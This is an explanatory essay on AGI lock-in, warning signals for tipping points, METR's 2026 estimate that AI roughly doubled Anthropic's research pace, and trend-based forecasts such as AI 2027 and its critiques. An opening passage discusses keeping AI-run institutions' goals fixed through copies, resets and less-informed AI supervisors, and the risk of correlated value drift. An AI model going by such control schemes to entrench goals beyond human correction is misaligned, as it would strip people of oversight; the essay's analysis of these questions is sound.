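In *AGI and Lock-in*, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AGI would make it possible to build institutions that pursue a fixed set of goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. By AGI they mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They mostly leave aside how likely such institutions are.

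An institution would have to be extremely reliable to keep an outcome in place for very long. An institution with a 1% chance of collapsing each year has only a 37% chance of lasting a century. To have a 90% chance of lasting a million years, it would need a yearly risk of about one in ten million.

Forethought lists the things that destabilised past states: foreign invasion, the death of leaders, new technology that favoured different values, and rebellion by supporters or subjects. If an institution run by loyal AI already dominated the world, it might avoid them all. Its AI staff would not age, it could watch for rebels everywhere, and it would have no foreign enemies.

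Copying would protect the institution's goals from accidental damage. Suppose each stored copy has an independent 1% chance of being corrupted before the next check. If the institution follows the majority of three copies, the chance of error is about 0.03%. With five copies, it is about 0.001%, and each further pair reduces it again.

The arithmetic works only if the copies' errors are independent, and changes in their values might not be. If every copy encounters the same new argument or situation, they could all change their judgment in the same way, and a majority vote would confirm the change. Forethought suggests regularly resetting AI systems to earlier, tested versions and using less-informed copies to supervise the others. If that failed, the institution could forbid research that might change its values, or stop technological progress altogether.

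An institution would have to be dominant before taking these last measures, though, because a stagnant one could not keep up with a rival. Forethought assumes that most of the world's economic and military powers would agree to create the institution and give it the means to defend itself. Such an agreement would be unprecedented, but Forethought argues that AI might make it easier, because countries could build AI systems to enforce a compromise that none of them could later break.

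The proposal also assumes that people can give AI the goals they intend, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably. Forethought is less certain about this part of the argument and the prevention of drift than about storing information. Karnofsky's case for the importance of this century relies on very stable civilisations. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”*, however, he names lock-in as one of the case's weak points and calls his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy".

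No government in history has lasted nearly this long. Forethought answers that even a small yearly chance of entering a permanent state adds up. A chance of 0.01% a year would reach 63% within 10,000 years and over 99% within 50,000. This is a reason to expect lock-in eventually, if the yearly chance does not fall towards zero, but not this century in particular. Lock-in could also preserve something good, such as basic rights or a ban on certain weapons, and the hope that a time of perils will end in lasting safety may depend on it.

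### Whether there would be a warning

*Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues, 2009) suggested that ecosystems, financial markets and the climate might show similar warning signs before they tip. The best-studied sign is critical slowing down, in which a system near a threshold takes longer to recover from small disturbances.

In the two-state model, a small disturbance takes 0.35 units of time to shrink by half at h = 0, 0.8 units at h = 0.3, and about 3.7 units at h = 0.38. Recovery is so slow at h = 0.38 because the balancing feedback is only slightly stronger than the reinforcing feedback. Scientists who cannot disturb a system on purpose can instead look for natural fluctuations that become larger and last longer.

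Such warning signs have appeared in real systems. *Early warning signals* (Boettiger, Ross and Hastings, 2013) describes experiments with yeast, cyanobacteria and a whole lake, where researchers introduced a predator and used a neighbouring lake for comparison. But it also describes collapses with no slowing down beforehand, including a model in which the fluctuations of a prey population became smaller before it died out. Slowing down can also be a false alarm, as Kefi (2013) found it before changes that were not catastrophic.

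Some systems tip because of a random shock or because conditions change too fast. *Tipping points in open systems* (Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2011) describes a simple climate model in which the temperature recovered when conditions changed at a rate of 0.18 a year but never recovered at 0.19, although the starting and ending conditions were the same in both cases. Neither kind of tipping requires a stable state to weaken beforehand, so the system may not give warning by recovering more slowly from small disturbances. By analogy, society might cope with a given advance in AI over thirty years but not over three. This is an argument for slowing AI development even if no particular capability is dangerous.

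Smoothly accelerating AI research might give no such warning either. Critical slowing down requires a system that returns to a resting state, and AI research is already growing. In the simple equation for the software loop, an r above 1 makes each doubling shorter than the last from the beginning, without any stable state disappearing. A failed training run may delay progress, but progress has no fixed level to return to. Recovery times would therefore not show how close the research was to a dangerous speed.

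Human control of institutions is a better candidate, because voters, courts and regulators do push back when something goes wrong. Observers could check whether people take longer to regain control after each serious AI incident, but they would need many comparable incidents. Conditions would also have to change much more slowly than institutions recover, and AI can improve substantially in the months a legislature takes to pass one law. Mowshowitz expects people to gradually lose the ability to change course, so there may be no single event to watch for. For the research loop, observers would do better to measure directly how much AI is speeding up research.

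## Measuring how much AI already speeds up AI research

METR made the most direct measurement so far, at Anthropic between August and October 2026, and estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. In informal polls that October, Anthropic staff said AI made them about twelve times as fast at their work. Both figures could be right, because people can work much faster while the models they build improve only somewhat faster.

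### From faster coding to faster progress

AI usually speeds up a company's overall progress less than it speeds up a single task. Coding is only part of a researcher's job, so faster coding speeds up the whole job by less. Researchers also need chips for their experiments, and AI help does not supply more chips. Models also improve partly because companies train them with more computing power, which would happen even if research went no faster.

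Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, worked through an example in July. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* had reported that its engineers each produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, while warning that this "almost certainly" overstated the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026) assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps them with nothing else. A standard economic model then gives:

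researcher's output = (code)^0.5 × (other work)^0.5

Eight times as much code makes a researcher 8^0.5, or 2.83, times as productive.

To get from researchers to research, Kwa borrows a rough formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group:

pace of research = (labour speed-up)^0.55 × (computing power)^0.45

The labour speed-up covers everything researchers do. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that a speed-up of 4 would make AI as valuable to the company as having every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour. In the example where AI multiplies code by 8 and each researcher's output by 2.83, research becomes 2.83^0.55, or 1.77, times as fast if computing power is unchanged. Doubling the pace of research would take a labour speed-up of about 3.5.

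Kwa concludes that code can partly replace other research work, because researchers produced eight times as much code as before. If they needed code and other work in fixed proportions, they would have a use for at most twice as much code. Even instant coding would only free the half of their time that coding used to take, which would let them double their other work. Varying how easily code replaces other work barely changes the estimated labour speed-up, which stays between 2.75 and 2.91 for the values Kwa considers most plausible. If AI helps less with important code than with routine code, the estimate falls to between 2.3 and 2.7.

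The main weakness of this estimate is that it relies on lines of code. In an earlier METR experiment, developers who could use AI wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for a task. Correcting for a factor in the middle of that range reduces the eightfold increase to 4.4-fold and the labour speed-up to about 2. People also use AI to write things they wouldn't have bothered to write by hand, such as a web page for watching their experiments run, and some write more code because it has become fun. Kwa's final estimate is a labour speed-up of about 2.5, though others at METR disagree with the analysis.

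### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) instead examined how fast Anthropic's models were improving. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, training, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

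The data included scores for models that Anthropic had never released. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that METR dated each model from the day most employees could use it. That is the right date because a new model can speed up research inside the company long before the public sees it. METR did not ask to test the unreleased models itself, so it relied on Anthropic's records.

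A test that distinguished between 2024 models may be far too easy for 2026 models. METR therefore used Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which puts old and new models on one scale. METR compared how fast Anthropic's scores rose between March 2024 and October 2025 with how fast they had risen since.

| Basis of the estimate | Recent pace divided by earlier pace |
|---|---|
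| Main analysis | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Other reasonable choices in the analysis | 1.1–2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2; neither 1.3 nor 3 would be surprising |

A ratio of 1.9 means that Anthropic made as much progress in one year as it would have made in almost two at the old pace. But the confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR also had to assume how the difficulty of test questions is distributed, and the ratio falls as low as 1.1 under some assumptions. Brinsa reports that METR thought most of these alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. The evidence for some acceleration is much stronger than the evidence for a doubling.

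The ratio depends as much on the earlier pace as on the recent one. Suppose the index now rises by 19 points a year. If it used to rise by 10, the ratio is 1.9, but if it used to rise by 13.5, the ratio is only 1.4. Anthropic may have had an unusually slow period before late 2025, or its older scores may be too low, which is one of METR's two explanations for the lower figure with all developers included. METR's other explanation is that Anthropic tunes its models less to the tests than its competitors do, in which case 1.4 would be too low for Anthropic.

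The unreleased models strengthen the case for a lasting change in pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that including them raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 and rules out a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 with an otherwise unchanged pace. The released models alone would fit that explanation.

None of this shows that AI caused the acceleration. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on Epoch's index had already begun rising almost twice as fast in April 2024. AI could do little research then, but models trained to reason at length before answering arrived at roughly the same time. Evidently, a new training method can almost double the pace of progress without AI doing the research.

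METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. It is confident that faster growth in training computing power was not the cause, but thinks other factors mattered a good deal in late 2025. The interviews gave mixed evidence. One researcher said people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to code and now try far more ideas, while another said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

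The 80% is AI's share of the increase in the pace of progress. If the pace doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would have been 1.2 times the old one. AI would then be multiplying the pace by 2/1.2, or about 1.7. METR found that AI was still mostly helping people and could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training by itself. But researchers described "signs of life", and METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

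### Evidence that readers cannot see

Anthropic had the right to remove anything non-public from METR's assessment, and it removed what METR called "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". This included estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers go faster. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but acknowledged the redactions made them harder to check.

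The redactions weaken the case for the 80% figure more than the case for the doubling. Outsiders can see much of the acceleration in Anthropic's released models, so the doubling claim does not depend entirely on METR. The 80% figure depends on evidence that only METR and Anthropic have seen, and METR says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. The figure is best treated as the opinion of well-informed people, who could still be wrong by a wide margin.

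That opinion is more credible because METR kept control of its methods and conclusions and could say where a redaction mattered. Its team also had not expected much acceleration, according to Mowshowitz, so it was not simply confirming what it already believed. But METR depends on companies for access, and acknowledges that it could lose access in future if it criticises redactions. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and improving its models, before METR had reached any conclusion on that question.

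Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the assessment came out as Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. A high estimate might have attracted investors or alarmed regulators, so it is unclear which way the company's interests would have biased the redactions.

### What companies and their staff report

The twelvefold figure comes from Slack polls in which Anthropic staff chose an emoji to show how much the most capable internal model sped up their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Respondents may remember a task that took an hour instead of a day and forget the work that AI did not help with.

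In a survey published in May, METR (2026) asked separately about speed and value. The median respondent reported working three times as fast because of AI, but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. The gain in speed can exceed the gain in value because AI makes it easy to do things that were hardly worth doing. Respondents estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and expected it to be 2.5 times as valuable in March 2027.

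In February, Anthropic used a staff survey to argue that the risk from automated research was very low. METR (2026) reviewed that argument and found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its small sample, its coarse answer options and the way Anthropic framed it. Anthropic also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but based that conclusion on other evidence, including its own tests.

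By August, Anthropic's position had changed. In the public version of its new risk report, summarised in Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company said AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just under 2, called it more likely too high than too low, and admitted that the true figure might exceed 2. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of the company's leading indicators, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

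The wording matters because Anthropic had used a lasting, AI-caused doubling of progress as a threshold in judging its models. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the early warning threshold. When the measurement is this uncertain, a company can place its models below such a threshold by choosing one reasonable method over another.

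A company can also report how much work AI does, which is different from how much AI speeds up research. In August, according to Benzinga, Anthropic said that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code merged into its production codebases. But code is only part of research. Suppose AI did a quarter of all research work without taking any human time, and people did the rest at their old speed. The same staff could then complete about 1.33 times as much work (1/0.75). The actual gain could be larger because AI also helps with work that people lead, or smaller because supervision takes time.

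### What controlled trials found

A controlled trial avoids the weaknesses of self-reports. METR ran one in early 2025 with experienced open-source developers, randomly assigning each of their tasks to be done with or without AI. AI made the developers about 20% slower, but afterwards they thought it had made them about 20% faster.

The slowdown finding is out of date, since those developers used far weaker tools than today's and many had little practice with them. But they also misjudged AI's effect on their work, which is still a reason for caution about every survey in this field. If people can be wrong even about whether AI helped them, Anthropic's emoji polls deserve very little weight. Kwa doubts that the error is as large at Anthropic, where employees have used AI heavily for a long time.

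METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions that METR later gathered more data on how AI accelerates developers. But Kwa says that a randomised trial was no longer feasible because developers were too attached to AI to work without it. Their reluctance suggests that they had come to find AI useful, but it also makes the benefit harder to measure. The people who gain most from AI are probably the least willing to give it up, so a trial limited to developers who would still work without it would tend to underestimate the average gain.

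### Tadepalli's case for a smaller effect

Karthik Tadepalli first published an explanation of METR's assessment that largely agreed with it, but argued two weeks later that AI probably explained much less of the acceleration. One of Tadepalli's objections is that METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training, but not in the computing power researchers use to try out ideas. Tadepalli thinks computing power for experiments almost certainly grew faster than usual, because a company whose researchers have become more productive should give them more chips. According to Greenblatt's model, if it grew at twice the usual rate, overall progress would be about 1.24 times as fast, even with no extra help from AI.

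AI might still have contributed indirectly, if Anthropic bought more chips for experiments because AI had made its researchers more productive. But whether progress came directly from AI or from more chips matters for predicting what happens next, because money and chip supply limit how long Anthropic can keep adding chips. Anthropic could resolve much of this dispute by publishing how fast its computing power for experiments has grown.

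Tadepalli's second objection is that METR's explanation requires an implausible labour speed-up. METR's 80% implies that AI makes overall progress roughly 1.6 times as fast. In Greenblatt's model, that requires a labour speed-up of about 7, far above Kwa's figure of 2.5 for the spring. Tadepalli calculates that with a speed-up of 7, Anthropic would be better off losing 98% of its researchers than losing its best AI, and doubts that Anthropic's staff would agree.

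The calculation assumes that a sevenfold labour speed-up has the same effect as having 49 (7²) times as many researchers, because extra people duplicate each other's work. The table applies the same reasoning to smaller speed-ups.

| Labour speed-up from AI | Share of researchers worth giving up to keep the AI | Share of experimental computing power worth giving up |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 41% | 27% |
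| 2 | 75% | 57% |
| 4 | 94% | 82% |
| 7 | 98% | 91% |

OpenAI asked its researchers about trades of this kind. At the median, they would give up 40% of their team's headcount, or 30% of its computing power, to use the best current AI instead of the older GPT-5.2. Both answers imply a labour speed-up of about 1.3 times, which would make overall progress only 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast. Tadepalli expects the real effect at Anthropic to be somewhat larger, but not much.

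The best reply is that OpenAI's question compared two AI systems. GPT-5.2 was already a capable coding model, and it came out after the period METR used as its baseline. If researchers with GPT-5.2 were 1.5 times as productive as researchers without AI, a further 1.3-fold gain would make them about twice as productive. The survey also covered a different company, and researchers may be reluctant to say how many of their colleagues they could do without. The survey is still better evidence than the emoji polls, because it made people consider what they would give up for the AI.

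But even a labour speed-up of 2 is far below 7. Combining Tadepalli's figures for experiments and for AI help (1.24 × 1.11) would make overall progress about 1.4 times as fast. That matches METR's estimate with all developers included and is within the range METR would not find surprising, but it is well below METR's central estimate. Anyone who accepts a full doubling therefore has to assume a large labour speed-up, another cause such as better hiring, or a flaw in Greenblatt's rough formula.

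Tadepalli's third objection is that Google DeepMind caught up with Anthropic and OpenAI. If better internal AI were decisive, a company with weaker internal AI should have fallen further behind. Six months earlier, DeepMind's public models were far behind those of the other two companies, and Tadepalli expected their stronger internal models to keep them ahead. By November, Google's new Gemini models had some of the best test results. DeepMind's own figures on automating research also looked more like OpenAI's than like METR's account of Anthropic.

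This is good evidence against the idea that one company's AI has already given it an unbeatable lead. It is weaker evidence against AI speeding up research in general, because all three companies could have sped up their research while DeepMind gained ground for other reasons, such as its access to Google's computing power. Tadepalli also accepts that a gap between the companies' internal models probably remains.

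### Tests that no longer separate the best models

On 20 November METR published results from its tests of publicly available models. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded that the abilities most relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

A test stops being informative once the best models solve nearly all of it. A rise from 50% to 90% is clear progress, but a rise from 96% to 98% may only mean that a model guessed the intended answer to a badly written question. METR had already noted that Anthropic's tests were approaching this point. Harder tests are expensive to build, especially if testers want to compare AI with people, because they have to pay skilled people to do the tasks to learn how long they take. That is manageable for a task that takes an afternoon, but not for hundreds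 of tasks that each take a month.

Tests that are too easy hide progress, so an acceleration can look like a steady trend. When only a few hard tests still distinguish the best models, the result depends more on how difficult analysts assume those tests are. Such assumptions moved METR's estimate for Anthropic between 1.1 and 2.9, and they will matter even more for the next generation of models. Tests of public models also exclude the systems companies use internally, where the acceleration at Anthropic was clearest.

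## Forecasting models built on trends

METR's assessment describes the pace of AI research in the autumn of 2026. A forecaster who wants a date for the Automated Coder or the Superhuman AI Researcher also has to assume how that pace will change. In most models, the forecaster picks a measure of AI ability, estimates how fast it has been growing, decides what level would count as reaching the milestone, and extends the trend to that level.

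The time horizon, the length of task an AI can complete, shows how much judgment these steps involve. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) estimated that the horizon was doubling about every 135 days that year, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days over the longer record. Suppose AI can do 15-minute tasks and the milestone is 250-hour tasks, about a month and a half of full-time work. Those tasks are a thousand times as long, so reaching the milestone would take about ten doublings, or 3.7 years at the 2025 rate and almost six years at the long-run rate. If the milestone were tasks that take ten years of work, it would require about six more doublings, which would add 2.3 to 3.6 years. Forecasters have to use judgment to choose both the period to fit and the milestone, because the data cannot settle either choice.

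The best-known early trend-based model appeared in Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI that could transform the economy, mostly from comparisons with the human brain and evolution. Cotra then estimated when falling chip prices, larger budgets and better algorithms would make that much computation affordable, and arrived at a median of about 2050. Most of the inputs were fairly accurate, but algorithms improved much faster than Cotra had assumed from the one study available at the time, which was enough to make the forecast look far too late. In 2022, Cotra moved the median to about 2040 through several changes that went beyond correcting the figure for algorithms, so other parts of the model were also open to revision.

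### Three ways to date the Automated Coder

The AI Futures Model is the most developed successor. Its central quantity is effective compute, which counts better software as if it were extra computing power. If a new method halves the computation needed to train a model of a given ability, the same chips provide twice as much effective compute. In the model, AI's help with research makes effective compute grow faster. The podcast LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2025) lists the model's three stages as automating coding, automating research taste, and the intelligence explosion.

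The model can only produce a date if its users specify how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs. Nobody knows this amount, so the forecasters estimate it from a trend they can observe. At first they used only the time horizon. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues added coding uplift and revenue as anchors, and each forecaster now decides how to weight the three.

METR measures the time horizon carefully, but it is unclear what horizon an AI would need to be an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. The measured horizon also depends heavily on the kind of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the horizon on software tasks that are cheap and easy to check is about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks, although its author had expected a factor of about four. On typical tasks inside AI companies, the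 estimated horizon is a third to a half as long as on METR's. A factor of 20 is 4.3 doublings, so if the horizon doubles every four months, the choice of tasks can move the forecast date by about 17 months.

Coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers, is the group's favourite anchor. It is closer to what the milestone means, so there is less doubt about the level required, but today's value is uncertain. A METR study found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, though keen users of AI tended to avoid taking part. Anthropic's staff survey in April gave an average of 4. Kokotajlo settled on 2, partly because Greenblatt had privately estimated 1.7 for research work as a whole.

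Revenue is the easiest of the three to observe. The group estimates that the leading AI company's annual revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch's capabilities index, and then guesses what revenue a company would have when it reached the milestone. But a company can also earn more without better AI, by using a larger share of its chips to serve customers or by raising its margins. It is also hard to say how much annual revenue would correspond to AI that can replace a team of software engineers.

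Lifland and colleagues were surprised that all three anchors gave similar dates, and found this somewhat encouraging. The agreement is weaker support than three independent measurements would be, because the same person chose the uncertain inputs for all three anchors and all three rely on the same assumptions about how fast effective compute will grow. The forecasters tried not to look at the results while choosing the inputs, but acknowledge that they may have leaned towards their existing views without noticing.

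### The August 2026 calculation

The group also published a version of the uplift method that anyone can work through by hand. It tracks uplift minus 1, because an uplift of 1 means AI gives no help. Kokotajlo's inputs were an uplift of 2 today, a doubling of (uplift − 1) every five months, and an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder.

The quantity therefore has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes log₂(19), or about 4.25, doublings. At five months each, this is about 21 months from August 2026, which gives May 2028. Changing one input at a time has these effects:

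| Change to the inputs | Doublings needed | Months | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2 | 21 | May 2028 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 4.2 | 15 | November 2027 |
| Uplift today of 4 | 2.7 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Uplift today of 1.2 | 6.6 | 33 | May 2029 |
| Uplift of 32 needed for the milestone | 5.0 | 25 | September 2028 |

The forecast date here depends least on the milestone level, as the group had hoped, and most on the present uplift. Changing the uplift from the survey figure to the top of METR's range delays the date by 20 months.

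In Anthropic's employee surveys, reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so (uplift − 1) rose twelvefold, doubling about every two months. The second survey covered Claude Mythos Preview, which was well above the company's long-term trend, and correcting for this gives a doubling time of 3.5 months. Kokotajlo chose a doubling time of five months, partly out of respect for Lifland and Greenblatt, who both thought growth was slower. If employees always overstate AI's help by the same proportion, their answers still give the right growth rate, but the wrong starting point. If they have become more enthusiastic over time, the growth rate is wrong too.

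Kokotajlo's actual median for the Automated Coder that month was November 2027, six months earlier than the hand calculation gave, partly because the doublings in the full model get shorter as AI takes over the last coding tasks.

### When each doubling is faster than the last

Growth that speeds up in this way is faster than exponential, and it was the most disputed part of the group's first model, which accompanied *AI 2027* in April 2025. The scenario was not derived directly from the model. Lifland explained in episode 50 of the podcast AXRP (2026) that the aim was to work through a scenario from start to finish, because few people had done so. But readers took the modelling as support for the date in the title.

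The model estimated when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that could do any coding task that an AI company's best engineer could, much faster and more cheaply. One version started from a time horizon of 15 minutes at an 80% success rate and assumed that the first doubling would take 4.5 months. The forecasters gave about 45% weight to a curve in which each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of ten years, while fellow forecaster Nikola Jurkovic thought a month and a half was enough. The table compares the two kinds of growth, assuming 2,000 working hours in a year and leaving out any help AI gives to research.

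| Horizon needed | Doublings | Months with steady doublings | Months if each doubling is 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months of work | 10 | 45 | 29 |
| 10 years of work | 16 | 73 | 37 |
| 1 trillion years of work | 53 | 238 | 45 |

If the doubling time stays constant, the disagreement between Lifland and Jurkovic changes the forecast by more than two years. If each doubling is shorter than the last, it changes the forecast by eight months, and even an absurd requirement of a trillion years adds only eight more. The shrinking doublings can never take more than 4.5/0.1, or 45, months in total, for the same reason that infinitely many software doublings fit into a few years when r is above 1.

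A central objection in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, by the computational physicist titotal, is that the curve reaches infinity on a fixed date no matter how capable AI is at the start. When a Reddit user changed the starting horizon in the simulation from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the most likely arrival date was still the middle of 2026, though the median was 2035. Titotal accepts that a curve that eventually breaks can still be a good approximation for a short time, but an unusual curve needs evidence. The forecasters had not explained why they chose 10%, and they treated it as certain in every simulation.

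One of the forecasters' arguments supported the opposite conclusion. They had noted that companies used to wait about seven months before releasing a finished model and now waited about one. But if the delay is shrinking, release dates make progress look faster than it is inside the companies. They removed this argument. They also argued that going from week-long to year-long tasks takes few new skills compared with going from hour-long to week-long ones. This may be true for people, but titotal doubts it for language models, which learn from examples and have far fewer examples of year-long projects than of shorter ones.

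The AI Futures Project paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes and published its full answer in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. Fixing one bug pushed the median forecast for a superhuman coder back by nine months. All the corrections together, including those from another critic, Peter Johnson, moved the median in the time-horizon version from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%, which the group argued was still high enough to take seriously.

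On the shape of the curve, it conceded only that its original reasoning was underdeveloped, and it concluded that faster-than-exponential growth should get a probability above 45%. Its main argument is that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, which steady doublings can never reach. This assumes that a task's length is the time people need to complete it. Someone who thinks of the horizon as a measure of difficulty, such as the number of steps in a task, will find an infinite horizon strange, because some problem will always be too hard.

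The argument works under the group's definition, but it only shows that the doublings must get shorter at some point. The horizon could double steadily for years and turn sharply upwards just before AI caught up with the best human engineers. The argument gives no reason to choose 10%, or to think that the shortening had begun by 2025. The observed fall in doubling time from 210 to 135 days fits a continuously accelerating curve, but it fits equally well with titotal's suggestion that a new kind of training moved AI once from a slow exponential to a faster one. The choice between exponential and accelerating growth still mattered in the model that replaced the original. Early in 2026, one person ran that model with horizons growing only exponentially in effective compute and got an Automated Coder in 2042.

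The two sides also disagree about whether anyone should act on such a model. titotal says that people in physics want either a strong theory or a good fit to past data before they rely on a model, and that this one had neither. Lifland answers that people cannot avoid relying on some forecast. Someone deciding whether to spend three years at law school is betting on a date for AGI even if they never think about it. Both recommend plans that would work over a wide range of dates. Lifland adds that "extreme uncertainty" is too vague to plan with, because someone who spreads the probability of AGI evenly over the next thousand years should act very differently from someone who gives some weight to the next five.

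### How the dates moved

The group replaced the original model in December 2025 and has revised its forecasts three times since. In the first row of the table, "AGI" means Top-Expert-Dominating AI.

| Published | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
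| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 | Likely in 2027 |

The December dates were later mainly because the group had lowered its estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding. The table makes that delay look smaller than it was, since an Automated Coder is much easier to reach than AGI.

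By April 2026 the dates had moved most of the way back. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the time horizon's present doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, after METR had revised its measurements and tested newer models. With ten doublings to go, that brings the forecast forward by 15 months. Kokotajlo also cut the horizon needed for an Automated Coder from three years to one, which brings it forward by about another six months. He made this second change because one model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him, so it depended more on judgment than the first, which came from measurements. The group also gave a little weight to researchers at AI companies who kept predicting earlier dates than its own.

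In August the new anchors moved the dates only about half a year earlier. As a cross-check, Kokotajlo used the pace of events relative to the scenario. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) had first put that pace at 65% of the scenario's and later at about 75%. The group also started simulating the time needed to train each new model, which made very fast takeoffs less common in its simulations. It clarified that its forecasts assume AI development goes as fast as technically feasible. Its earlier documents had implied some allowance for other delays, so comparisons with older dates are not exact.

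The November change was much larger, and the table again understates it because the milestone became harder. In August, Kokotajlo gave a Superhuman AI Researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Less than three months later, all the authors thought it would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down, and gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028.

### The November surprise

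Lifland and colleagues inferred from METR's report that AI was speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had given this less than a 4% chance of happening by November. According to 凤凰网, the group's reconstruction of the trend in *AI 2027* did not reach 1.7 until about April 2027, so reality seemed to be five months ahead of the scenario on this measure, though it had been behind on most others.

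The group made several simple forecasts that do not depend on the full model. The most cautious assumption is that the recent pace continues. Anthropic's score on its version of Epoch's index used to rise by about 15 points a year and now rises by about 29, according to 凤凰网. The group's straight-line forecast assumes the same for research taste. Other methods extrapolate from the share of research tasks that AI does at Anthropic, the speed-up that its staff report, and the extra speed-up per point on Epoch's index.

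| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Research taste improves at its recent pace | July or September 2027 |
| Speed-up per point on Epoch's index keeps growing | July or December 2027 |
| Anthropic's automation levels keep rising | Late 2027 |
| Reported labour speed-up grows exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Full model, filtered to match a speed-up of 1.7 | February 2027 |

Four of the five estimates point to 2027, but they draw heavily on data from one company over about a year, so they are not independent evidence. The latest date comes from reports by the company's own staff, which are probably too optimistic. Correcting those reports downwards would make that date even later.

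Filtering produces the earliest date. The full model runs thousands of simulations, each with different values for the uncertain inputs, such as how quickly research taste improves. If 400 out of 10,000 simulations reach a speed-up of 1.7 by November 2026, the forecaster discards the other 9,600 and looks at when a Superhuman AI Researcher arrives in the 400 that remain. This applies Bayes' rule to simulations and is a sensible way to learn from new data. The forecast then also reflects everything else the remaining simulations have in common.

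The surviving simulations have very good AI research taste in common. In the median one, AI already had the taste of a median human researcher by September 2026, so it had little further to go. Lifland and colleagues then added a second condition, that the speed-up had been 1.2 in May, and the predicted date became later. A rise from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months means that (speed-up − 1) doubled about every 3.3 months. In most of the simulations that passed the first filter, it had been growing faster than that. The filtered date is not very stable, since one extra data point changed it.

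Filtering can only choose among simulations the model can produce. If the model leaves out something important, so does every simulation, and those that pass the filter may match the data for the wrong reason. For instance, AI might greatly speed up research by running more experiments while its research taste is still poor. The model could reach 1.7 mainly by assuming better taste, and would then predict that AI was about to replace the researchers who choose the experiments. METR itself found that AI could not yet contribute much on its own to the most important parts of training, which is a reason to take this possibility seriously.

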